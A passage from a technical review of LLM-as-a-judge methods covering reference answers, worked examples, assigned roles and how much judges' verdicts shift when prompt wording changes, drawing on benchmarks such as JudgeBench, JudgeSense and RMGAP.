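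GPT-4o was tested as the judge with two prompts. The plain prompt asks only which answer is better. The Arena-Hard prompt tells the judge to write its own answer, analyse both candidates and then give a verdict.

| Prompt | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |

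With the longer prompt, the judge passed 20 more of the 350 pairs. Some of that gain may come from the analysis rather than the self-written answer, since the prompt adds both. The plain prompt's 50.9% is better than guessing, although Tan and colleagues say it is not. A judge passes a pair only if it favours the correct answer in both orders, so one that flipped a coin each time would pass only 25% of pairs.

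A simple model explains why the gain is small. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct with probability $p$. When it is wrong, it matches the wrong candidate with probability $m$. If the judge always picks the candidate that matches its own answer, and guesses when neither does, then

accuracy = $p + (1 - p)(1 - m)/2$.

With $m$ at 0.5, a judge that solves 90% of the questions would pick the right answer 92.5% of the time, and one that solves 50% would pick it 62.5% of the time. If all of the second judge's wrong answers matched the wrong candidate, its accuracy would fall to 50%. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions when asked directly. It also wrote all the wrong candidates, so its own wrong answers probably matched them fairly often.

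Other models showed the same link between solving and judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while Llama 3.1 405B solved 57.7% and judged 56.9% correctly. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell to 44.8%. The link is looser within single subjects. GPT-4o judged 75.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved only 58.9% of the problems, perhaps because mistakes in written working are easier to spot than to avoid. In code, it solved 73.8% of the problems but judged only 59.5% of the pairs correctly.

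Lin and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, giving a judge its own previously written answer as a reference beat ordinary step-by-step judging only if the judge could solve more than roughly half of the questions. They expect this threshold to differ on other datasets. Self-written references also made a judge's success in judging answers to a question depend much more on whether it had solved that question. This makes it easier to predict which model will judge well, but it also means that the judge will reject a correct answer because its own was wrong.

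A stronger model helped far more than the longer prompt. With the same Arena-Hard prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, released in early 2025, scored 70.6% on JudgeBench at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort, where it judged every code pair correctly. Today's leading models can solve much harder problems than GPT-4o could, so they should gain more from reference answers they write themselves on questions of this kind. The same limit would still apply to problems they can't solve.

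### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, but an example of a good answer might still help a judge. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 open models as judges, on five datasets of answer pairs that people had labelled. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the reference answers. The table shows average accuracy over the 11 judges, and its last column covers all five datasets.

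| Prompt | Reference | LLMBar, adversarial pairs | MT-Bench | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 61.7 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Plain | Judge's own | 66.7 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Plain | GPT-4o's | 66.3 | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| Detailed rules | None | 67.8 | 70.9 | 73.7 |
| Detailed rules, with instructions for using the reference | GPT-4o's | 74.9 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
| Pick the answer closest to the reference | GPT-4o's | 74.1 | 76.3 | 77.7 |

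Including GPT-4o's answer in the plain prompt as a reference raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. The gain was much larger when the prompt also told the judge to check each candidate's facts against the reference, compare how closely each candidate matched it, and mark down material that went beyond it.

Shi and colleagues report that the longer prompt gained 6.8 points over the plain prompt. Its other rules, such as following the instruction exactly and keeping the answer brief, added 1.4 points without any reference, which leaves 5.4 points for the reference and its instructions. The paper's results for individual judges average out to a slightly smaller figure, about 4.2 points.

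Separating the effect of the reference from that of the detailed rules also matters for weak judges. Llama-3-8B improved from 60.1% to 72.3% with the rules alone and to 77.5% with the reference added, so the reference accounts for about 5 of the 17.4 points that the paper presents as a benefit of references. Mistral-Nemo is a better example of a judge that needed the reference, because the rules alone lowered its accuracy from 65.6% to 63.7% and the reference raised it to 73.2%. Among the stronger judges, Llama-3.1-70B gained 0.3 points from the reference and Qwen-2.5-14B lost 0.9.

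The judges also agreed with each other more often when they had the reference, on 81.4% of verdicts instead of 76.6%. More agreement is desirable when the reference is good. But if the reference is wrong, the judges will tend to make the same mistake, and a vote among them won't reveal it.

### When judging becomes answer matching

In the last row of the table, a judge that only had to pick the answer most similar to GPT-4o's scored 77.7%, close to the best prompt's score. A judge can therefore get much of the benefit of a reference without independently assessing quality.

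Even weak models can grade replies well when the reference is a short factual answer. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), Badshah and Sajjad gave judges a question, the known answer and a model's reply, and asked whether the reply was true or false. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Llama-3.1-70B reached a kappa of 0.93 with the majority verdict of three human markers when it graded GPT-3.5's replies. Agreement was lower on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions and where replies can be harder to match to a reference. People accepted 55% of Llama's replies there, while the judges accepted 48% by majority vote.

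A high score in such a test shows that a judge can compare two texts, but not that it could have picked the right answer without help, as best-of-N sampling on a new request requires. A reward model benchmark that supplied the correct answer would therefore overstate how well its judges work in that setting. The problem would be extreme on RewardBench 2, where the labelled correct response is one of the four candidates. A judge given that response as the reference could pass by finding the identical text.

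References from other sources are fair to use if the developer will also have them in practice. A judge can always write its own reference answer with an extra call. A developer can also get one from a stronger model, though for a live request it would often make more sense to show the user that answer and skip the judging.

References are more useful in training, because the requests are known in advance and the aim is to improve a weaker model. Shi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write references for 60,000 training requests, which cost about $40. They trained Llama-3-8B to imitate these references, then had the resulting model judge its own new answers and trained it on the verdicts. The final model scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval and 58.7 on Arena-Hard when the judge prompt included the references, and 67.5 and 53.8 when it did not. For a Qwen model, the references added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval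 and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. Both models improved substantially in coding and mathematics, but Qwen gained less on creative tasks. A reference is a poor guide when a good answer can look quite different from it, and the instruction to discourage extra material could make this worse.

### Worked examples

A worked example is a finished judgement of another item. In the rating format, it can show what a 6 out of 10 looks like, which the scale alone does not. In the comparison format, examples can show which faults decide a verdict and how often a tie is acceptable. But the judge may also pick up accidental patterns, such as the first answer winning several examples in a row.

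Zheng and colleagues tested a judge prompt containing three worked examples, with judgements written by GPT-4. The first answer was better in one example, the second was better in another, and the last example was a tie. Three judges compared two GPT-3.5 answers to each of the 80 MT-Bench questions in both orders. The table shows how often each judge gave the same verdict both times, and includes the changes of wording tried in the same test.

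| Prompt | Claude-v1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.8% | 46.2% | 65.0% |
| Three worked examples | 63.7% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Short version | 22.5% | 38.8% | 62.5% |
| Assistants renamed | 56.2% | 51.2% | 66.2% |
| A score for each answer | 20.0% | 55.0% | 51.2% |

The examples made every judge more consistent, but they did not make GPT-4 agree with people noticeably more often. The two answers in the test came from the same model and were often hard to tell apart, so the judges may have become more consistent by learning from the third example to declare more ties, without getting better at finding the stronger answer.

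Examples can replace one bias with another, as they did for GPT-3.5. With the default prompt, it favoured the first answer on 50.0% of questions and the second on 1.2%. With the examples, it favoured the first on 16.2% and the second on 28.7%. Zheng and colleagues kept the prompt without examples as their default, partly because the longer prompts made each call four times as expensive.

More recent tests suggest that examples help when they convey a standard the judge would not otherwise apply. In Jayarao and colleagues' test, seven examples helped much more on safety and trick instructions than on mathematics and code. A judge can infer how the benchmark treats refusals from one marked refusal, but a solved equation is little help in checking the next one. Lail and Markham's scored example added almost nothing once they averaged eight scores.

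Worked examples don't require the correct answer to the item being judged, so a developer can use them on new requests. The developer still needs trustworthy labels for the examples themselves. Examples taken from the benchmark can also show the judge how its better answers were chosen, as category criteria can.

### Assigned roles

The phrase "impartial judge" opens the MT-Bench prompts and has spread widely, including to the RewardBench 2 rating prompt. Badshah and Sajjad gave their judges this role to reduce bias, citing Zheng and colleagues. But neither group's experiments show that the phrase makes a judge more impartial. Zheng and colleagues' prompt comparisons don't isolate the role, and Badshah and Sajjad varied explanations, criteria and the form of the verdict.

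The closest test is the short version in the table, which dropped several instructions from the default prompt, including the warning against position bias and the request for an explanation. Consistency fell by one question out of 80 for Claude-v1, two for GPT-4 and six for GPT-3.5. These differences are small, and dropping the request for an explanation could have caused them as easily as dropping the warning. Even with the default prompt, which contained both the role and the warning, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 35% of questions when the answers swapped places.

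Renaming the two assistants had a much larger effect on one judge, Claude-v1. It favoured the first answer on 75.0% of questions under the default prompt, but on only 11.2% after the renaming. It had apparently been favouring the label "Assistant A", even though it was told not to favour certain names.

An "expert" role adds no information about the item. Krumdick and colleagues' judges failed on finance questions they couldn't answer, and calling them financial experts would not have supplied the missing accounting rule. A role might still make a judge stricter. That may not change the winner of a comparison, but in the rating format a "strict examiner" role might spread out the scores and reduce ties. A fair test would change only the role, not the criteria or output format, and report the tie rate alongside accuracy.

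## How much do verdicts change when only the wording changes?

Rewording a prompt is meant to leave the task unchanged, so a verdict that changes anyway depends on the phrasing. Adding a rubric or a reference answer is different because it gives the judge new information, and the changed verdict may be a better one. In the best-controlled test so far, rewording lowered judges' agreement with their own verdicts by about 3 to 6 points when they chose between two options, and by 18 points when they rated texts on a five-point scale. Other studies report larger effects, partly because their rewordings also changed what the judge had to look for.

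### Separating wording from noise

When a judge's verdicts change after a prompt is reworded, the wording may not be responsible for every change, because judges also give different verdicts when the identical prompt runs twice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* ran the same comparisons 50 times at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of the runs went against the judge's majority verdict. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6% on the other 15. At temperature 0, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's runs and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's went against the majority. The runs also shuffled the order of the two answers, so position bias may account for some of these disagreements.

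Repeat agreement is how often a judge gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again. To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to compare repeat agreement with how often the judge's verdicts agree across two wordings.

For example, a judge might answer yes to the same yes-or-no item 90% of the time under wording A and 60% of the time under wording B. If each wording runs once, the two verdicts agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so they differ 42% of the time. Two runs of wording A agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two runs of wording B agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The average of these, 0.67, is the repeat agreement, so the judge would disagree with itself 33% of the time even without rewording. The change in wording therefore accounts for only 9 of the 42 percentage points.

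The same calculation works for any set of possible verdicts. If the judge gives verdict $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other, then

agreement across wordings − repeat agreement = $\sum p_k q_k - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum p_k^2 + \sum q_k^2\right) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum (p_k - q_k)^2$.

In the example, this is −½ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = −0.09. The result is negative whenever the wording affects the probabilities at all, so the size of the drop in agreement matters much more than the fact that rewording causes one.

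Bellibatlu and colleagues use this difference as the main measure in JudgeSense. Each item goes to the judge four times, twice with each wording. The table shows three results for ratings of summary coherence. In the last row, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent program that sent it 50 items at a time and did not let the researchers set the temperature.

| Judge | Same rating after rewording | Same rating from the identical prompt | Loss from rewording |
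|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 99.8% | 20.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.6% | 67.0% | 5.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, inside an agent program | 56.0% | 68.4% | 12.4 points |

DeepSeek changed its rating far more often than Haiku did when the prompt was reworded, but it also changed its rating on a third of the items when the prompt stayed the same. So only 5.4 of its 38.4 percentage points of disagreement can be attributed to the wording.

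That doesn't mean DeepSeek is less sensitive to wording than Haiku, because noise can also hide an effect. If a judge always returns yes under one wording and no under another, the loss is 100 points. If noise makes it return yes 80% of the time under the first wording and 20% under the second, agreement across wordings is 32% and repeat agreement is 68%. The loss shrinks to 36 points, although the rewording still reverses the judge's usual verdict. The same thing happened to Haiku in the agent program, where its ratings became much less stable while its measured loss fell from 20.6 points to 12.4.

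Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore disregard any result where repeat agreement is below 90%. This rule removes 11 of the 98 judge-task combinations, including DeepSeek's coherence ratings. It affects the measured loss because repeat agreement is part of the measure, but without the rule, the average loss on coherence falls only from 18.1 to 15.8 points, and the average losses on the other tasks change by half a point or less.

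### What rewording costs

JudgeSense has 880 items, all with human labels from existing datasets. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges from eight vendors on four tasks. The judges marked statements as true or false, rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, picked the more relevant of two passages, and picked the better of two chatbot responses. The researchers wrote five instructions for each task and had the judges evaluate every item under two of them. For instance, one prompt for comparing chatbot responses asks which response is better, and another asks the judge to choose the stronger response.

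| Task | Average loss | Range across judges | Clearly more than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 18.1 points | 6.2 to 33.2 | Yes |
| Factuality | 5.7 points | 1.2 to 14.0 | Yes |
| Preference | 4.5 points | 0.0 to 13.1 | Not established |
| Relevance | 3.4 points | −0.8 to 11.4 | Not established |

The last column uses a threshold of 2 points, the smallest loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider important in practice. They set it after seeing the first judge's results. If all the judges are treated as independent, the average loss is clearly above the threshold on every task. But seven of the 25 judges are Qwen models from Alibaba, and models from one vendor share much of their training data and methods, so a single shared weakness could count as up to seven separate findings. Grouping the judges by vendor makes the margins of error about 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide. Only coherence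 and factuality are then clearly above the threshold, though preference narrowly misses. The best estimates for preference and relevance are still above 2 points, so the test doesn't show that rewording is harmless for those tasks.

Much of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, because a judge has more ways to give inconsistent answers when it has five options instead of two. When the researchers counted 4 and 5 as "high" and 1 to 3 as "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, only about a third more than the loss on factuality. Most of the changed ratings moved by one point.

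In the rating format, the highest whole-number score wins and ties are common, so a one-point change can turn a win into a tie or a tie into a loss. But if a new wording makes the judge stricter with all four answers to a request, every score may drop by a point and the winner stays the same. JudgeSense rates one summary at a time and doesn't use the scores to pick a winner, so it can't show which of these outcomes is more common.

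The preference task is closer to the comparison format of a reward model benchmark, but its judges replied with a single letter, whereas the RewardBench 2 prompts ask for an explanation first. The researchers also turned off built-in reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, and none of the judges was an OpenAI model.

The preference results also limit how much rewording can change accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict under both wordings 91.1% of the time, so its accuracy can differ between them by at most about 9 points, and by less if some verdicts changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

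Larger models were not reliably more stable. The Qwen 3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points respectively on factuality, and 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance. Among the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable and Llama 4 Scout the least.

### How a test of wording can go wrong

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults. It always put the right answer first and had only 75 items, which the researchers had hard-coded but described as taken from benchmarks.

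Another fault shows how easily a rewording can change the task. Most of the factuality prompts asked whether a statement was accurate, but one asked whether it contained errors. A judge that correctly answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second counted as having changed its verdict. Every judge therefore appeared unstable to almost the same degree, which suggested a fault in the test because a real weakness would have varied from model to model.

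The three judges in the first version all came from Anthropic and behaved much alike, so the choice of task seemed to matter more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the two matter about equally, and the researchers have withdrawn their original claim.

The rebuilt version had new faults before its release. In one, the prompts alternated across items in the same pattern as the correct answers, so a prompt's wording revealed the correct answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found such problems by checking how well simple rules that require no understanding would score, such as always picking the longer response. In the released version, that rule scores 50.8% on preference and 48.2% on relevance.

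No independent person or model has tested the assumption that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs ask for the same judgement. The paper prints all 20 instructions, which are short, so readers can check for themselves. Most pairs look as close in meaning as ordinary English allows.

### Five versions of longer prompts

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested longer prompts of the kind developers use. They took prompts from published evaluation methods and had Claude 3 Opus write four alternatives to each. Five models then judged 33 combinations of dataset and task with all five versions, at near-zero temperature, for a total of 825 conditions.

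The paper measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and treated the five wordings as five raters. Kappa was 0.89 when the same prompt ran five times. The paper's main claim is that kappa fell to 0.24 with five different wordings.

The paper's table shows higher agreement than its text. The table lists kappa for each model on each task, and the average is 0.40. The text gives averages of 0.21 for yes-or-no questions and 0.28 for rating scales, but the corresponding rows of the table average 0.34 and 0.46. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figures may pool verdicts from different models as well as different wordings, since the accompanying chart covers both. Disagreement between GPT-4o and Llama would then count as an effect of wording. The table keeps each model separate, so 0.40 is the better estimate, though it is still a large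 drop from 0.89.

Some of that drop comes from changes in the prompts' content. The largest drop was on a prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10, where the average kappa was 0.28. The original prompt lists the same six qualities as the RewardBench 2 rating prompt, including depth and creativity. One alternative lists accuracy, completeness and whether the response fully addresses the question, and another lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A creative but incomplete answer could reasonably get different scores under these prompts. Some of the alternative prompts for judging summaries also add a reference summary.

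The prompts for checking whether a source text supports an answer are much closer paraphrases, and kappa there was 0.69. The five correctness prompts also give nearly identical rules, but kappa was 0.47. Agreement on this task also varied by model. GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85, almost as high as with an unchanged prompt, while Qwen3-VL reached only 0.20.

Some of the results look worse than they are because of how Fleiss' kappa is calculated. It counts a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, just like a 2 and a 9. On the yes-or-no questions, kappa was low even though the original prompt agreed with the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. Like ordinary kappa, Fleiss' kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, for example when almost every reply in a dataset is understandable.

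Subasic and colleagues also compared judges with people. Ten annotators rated 650 items using the same sets of reworded instructions, and their kappa was 0.80. Two older annotation studies cited in the paper found that rewording the guidelines lowered kappa by about 0.1. People therefore seem less affected by wording than these judges, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, which could make them look higher than ordinary kappas.

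### Agreement with people and the ranking of models

Many individual verdicts changed, but the judges' overall agreement with people hardly did. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the correlation between those ratings and the judge's scores was 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 with the original prompt, and 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49 with the best of the five wordings on each dataset. No wording was best on all three. These results would be expected if the judge made about as many mistakes with each wording, but on different items.

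Even when average scores are fairly stable, a small shift can change how a benchmark ranks two models with similar scores. Subasic and colleagues used the five wordings to rank four models on 100 items per task, and averaged the results over three such samples. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| What the judge rated | Kendall's tau | Changes in rank between wordings |
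|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue, overall quality | 1.00 | 0% |
| Topical conversations | 0.83 | 10.0% |
| Dialogue with an assigned persona | 0.80 | 10.0% |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 40.0% |
| Correctness of answers on SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18 | 43.3% |

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to fourth. Rankings were least stable on this factual task and perfectly stable on everyday dialogue, even though the dialogue prompt had one of the lowest kappas in the study. This can happen because a ranking depends on the gaps between the models as well as on the stability of the verdicts. A few changed verdicts can reorder four models that answer reading questions almost equally well, while a model that writes much better dialogue than another will stay ahead even when many scores change. A new wording can also raise or lower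 every model's scores together, which leaves their order the same.

The ranking test included no repeated runs of the same prompt. Models with nearly equal scores might have swapped places even without a change in wording, so 43.3% is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

These rankings compare the models that wrote the answers, but a reward model benchmark ranks the judges. Each judge may react differently to a new wording, so the wording can raise one judge's score and lower another's, which makes the effects less likely to cancel out.

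### Does a vote over several wordings help?

Subasic and colleagues recommend using all five wordings and accepting a score only if more than half of them produce it. The table compares several ways of combining the scores by how well the results correlate with human ratings.

| Dataset | Original prompt only | Average of five wordings | Majority score, other items dropped | Majority score, average where there is none |
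|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The majority rule looks best, but it leaves out every item on which the five wordings don't agree. On rating scales, they agreed on only 58.7% of items, which are probably the easier ones. Suppose a judge is right on 53 of the 59 items where the wordings agree and 23 of the 41 where they don't. Dropping those 41 items would raise its accuracy from 76% to 90% without changing any verdicts.

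The last column keeps all the items by using the average where there is no majority. It beats the plain average on Upheld but does worse on the other two datasets, so there is little reason to prefer a majority vote to averaging when every item counts.

Averaging improves on the original prompt on all three datasets, but the experiment can't show whether the different wordings are responsible. Averaging eight scores from one unchanged prompt also raised accuracy in Lail and Markham's test, and Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with repeated runs of a single prompt. A fair comparison would give both methods five calls and run the single prompt at a higher temperature, because averaging five nearly identical scores would change little.

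To save money, they also trained a small model to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, so that the software could skip the other four wordings. They estimate that this cuts the average number of calls from five to about two, but they apply the model's 69% success rate on stable items to all items. On rating scales, only 44% of first verdicts matched the majority. Given that share, and the 15% of unstable items that the model wrongly classifies as stable, the average is about three calls.

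### Tests that change more than the wording

Two other studies are often relevant to arguments about wording, although neither changed only the wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared its standard prompt with a second one on ten questions, using two judges and 20 runs for each combination. The majority verdict differed between the two prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

Some of those five differences are probably noise. The study estimates that the majority verdict from 20 runs matches the verdict from 50 runs about 97% of the time, so two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt would disagree about 6% of the time, or in roughly one case out of 20. The second prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so any remaining effect could come from those instructions rather than the wording. With only ten questions, the true rate could easily be half or twice the 25% reported.

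*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that assess how AI agents use software tools. The judge scores a plan on four points, such as whether the agent picked the right tools and called them in the right order. A program with access to the correct plan provides the reference scores. The study compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that defines each point and sets a fixed format for the scores.

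Verma and colleagues found that when Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama-3.3-70B, the structured prompt brought the judge's scores 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the program's, the largest effect of any setting they tried. In a repeat test with QwQ-32B judging plans by SmolLM3-3B, a much weaker model, the gain was 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but the structured prompt did 0.8 points worse on hard tasks. Testing only the first pair of models would have suggested a consistent gain of about 5 points at every level of difficulty.

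They also changed a single instruction, which told the judge to give full marks by default when it had no correct plan to compare with. Changing the default to half marks on hard tasks improved agreement with the program by 1.0 point or less for the three strongest agents, but by 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B. A generous default hides more errors when more of the plans are bad, so the effect of a prompt can depend on the quality of the answers in the test as well as on the judge.

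### Is sensitivity to wording an artefact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are much less sensitive to wording than many studies suggest. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, with each question in 12 versions paraphrased by GPT-4o, and scored the answers in two ways.

Traditional scoring relies on fixed rules. On multiple-choice questions, for example, software ignores the model's written reply and checks which answer option the model assigns the highest probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the wording. When a judge model compared each written reply with the correct answer instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings fell from 28 points to 0.5. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent,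 with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, support this explanation. The scoring software for MATH can treat ½ and 0.5 as the same answer, and rule-based scoring gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Rigid scoring had exaggerated the effect of wording, but it did not account for all of it. When people marked a sample of the answers, the model was either right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12 on only 73% of questions.

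Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this work varies the prompt of the model that answers the questions, but not the judge's prompt. Using a judge to solve the scoring problem still requires measuring how stable the judge is. The judge's task in these tests was also easy, since it had the correct answer and only needed to decide whether the reply matched it. Verdicts could vary much more when the judge has no reference answer.

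JudgeSense also argues that formatting can't inflate its results, because judges choose from a small set of fixed answers. That holds for most of the data. However, JudgeSense counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement, and on the relevance task 32.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies were unreadable under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other. The model's measured loss of 15.8 points is therefore weak evidence about its judgement, and the researchers exclude it. On coherence, where the losses were largest, almost every judge's replies were readable, so Hua and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for the main result.

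### Rewording the user's request

These tests all reword either the judge's instructions or the questions given to the answering model. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead rewords the user's request, which the judge reads along with the answers. This method can also test scalar reward models, since they read the request but have no judge prompt.

Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four answers in different styles and a request that suits each one. In an item about armed robbery, for example, a short, formal explanation suits a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a request for help with a safety workshop for teenagers. Every request comes in three wordings. A reward model is consistent on an item if it ranks the four answers in the same order for all three wordings. This is a demanding standard because four answers have 24 possible orders.

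The best of the 24 reward models picked the right answer only 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.8% when it compared all four answers at once and 20.0% when it rated them one at a time. The second score is below chance because a tie for the top score counts as a failure.

Zhou and Li found that scalar models balanced accuracy and consistency better, while generative judges tended to do well on one and worse on the other. This may partly reflect how the measure works. A judge that gives nearly every answer a 7 can be very consistent but almost never right. A scalar model also normally returns the same scores each time it reads the same text, while a generative judge may not, and the measure doesn't account for that difference. Running each wording twice, as in JudgeSense, would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the change in wording and how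 much would occur even with identical wording.

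## Can one prompt serve every judge, or must it be fitted to each?

A prompt that improves one judge can make another worse. Lail and Markham's mathematics criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Experiments with more judges have found the same pattern in other tasks, though a few prompt changes helped every judge tested. Developers who borrow a prompt therefore need to test it on the judge they plan to use.

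### Main effects and interactions

Suppose two judges take the same benchmark with two prompts and get these accuracies.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| Judge B | 78% | 76% | 77% |
| Average | 74% | 78% | 76% |

The main effect of the prompt is the difference between the column averages, so Prompt 2 is better by 4 points on average. The main effect of the judge is the difference between the row averages, so Judge B is better by 2 points on average. But Prompt 2 raised Judge A's accuracy by 10 points and lowered Judge B's by 2. This is called an interaction, which means that the prompt's effect depends on the judge. Here it also reverses the ranking, because Judge B leads by 8 points with Prompt 1 and Judge A leads by 4 with Prompt 2.

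The size of an interaction is what remains after subtracting the main effects. Judge A is 1 point below the overall average of 76%, and Prompt 1 is 2 points below it. With no interaction, Judge A would score 76 − 1 − 2 = 73% with Prompt 1. It actually scored 70%, so the interaction is −3 points. In the other three cells it is also 3 points, up or down. Squaring the three effects gives 1 for the judge, 4 for the prompt and 9 for the interaction, or 7%, 29% and 64% of the total. Such a share is called eta squared:

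η² = (sum of squares for one source of variation) / (total sum of squares).

Even when the prompt's share is small, the prompt may have large effects that go in opposite directions for different judges and cancel out in the average.

### Nine strategies, four judges and 27 languages

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) measured these shares on more than a million scores. Four open-weight judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 2.5 72B) rated translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to mathematics problems in 27 languages on a scale from 1 to 5. The nine prompting strategies included a plain prompt, worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, an expert role, and instructions in the same language as the text.

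The judge accounted for 8.7% of the variation in scores, the strategy for 1.2% and their interaction for 5.6%. The rest includes differences between languages and between individual texts. The interaction was nearly five times as large as the strategy's main effect, so averaging over judges hides most of a strategy's effect on each judge. The table gives the percentages for each task. The translation column leaves out SSA-MTE, a set of machine translations whose quality varied widely between languages.

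| Source of variation | All tasks | Translation | Summaries | Questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 8.7 | 4.8 | 43.8 | 25.1 | 22.2 |
| Strategy | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Interaction | 5.6 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 24.7 | 29.7 |

A single unusual combination of judge and prompt may account for much of the interaction. With the plain prompt, Gemma gave answers to questions an average score of 2.29, while scores on that task generally averaged above 4.5. With the other strategies, its scores were in the same range as the other judges'. If every combination of four judges and eight strategies produced the same average score except one, the interaction would still account for about two-thirds of the variation between the averages. A large interaction is therefore not enough to show that every judge needs its own prompt.

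In the paper's most striking comparison, switching from the plain English prompt to instructions in the language of the text raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points but lowered Aya's by 0.32 and the two Qwen judges' by 0.20 and 0.10. Gemma's rise may largely be a recovery from its unusually low scores with the plain prompt. That can't explain Aya's fall, which was concentrated in a few languages: 2.16 points in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa, 1.20 in Swahili and 1.19 in Persian.

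The translated prompts changed more than the language. The Catalan one, for example, calls the judge an expert, adds labels for the two ends of the scale, and omits the instruction to score each quality before giving an overall score. Native speakers checked only some of the translations, but the Persian prompt was among them, so bad translation probably doesn't explain all of Aya's losses.

A change in scores also doesn't necessarily mean a change in accuracy. About 65% of the items were human-written reference texts, most of which should deserve high scores, so a judge that gave everything a 5 would appear highly accurate on them. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore also compared the judges' scores with human ratings of machine-written texts. The table shows the correlations on SSA-MTE, which covers 11 African languages.

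| Strategy | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert role, in English | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| English instructions, with a note about the text's language | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 |
| Instructions in the text's language | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Translate the text into English first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 |

Here too the better prompt depends on the judge. Instructions in the text's language gave Gemma its highest correlation and Aya its lowest. The three judges other than Aya all did slightly better with these instructions than with the English ones in the second row.

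The expert role beat those same English instructions for all four judges. It also had the highest average correlation when two English-language test sets were included, at 0.483 against 0.422. This is better evidence for assigned roles than the earlier experiments. However, the role also named the two languages and described the judge as trained in MQM, a professional system for classifying translation errors, which may have indicated what standard to apply.

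Judges from the same family may respond to prompts in similar ways. Across strategies, the two Qwen judges' average scores had a correlation of 0.82, while Gemma's correlations with the other three judges were between −0.17 and 0.03. This is only one pair of related models, so it is weak evidence that a prompt will work throughout a family.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

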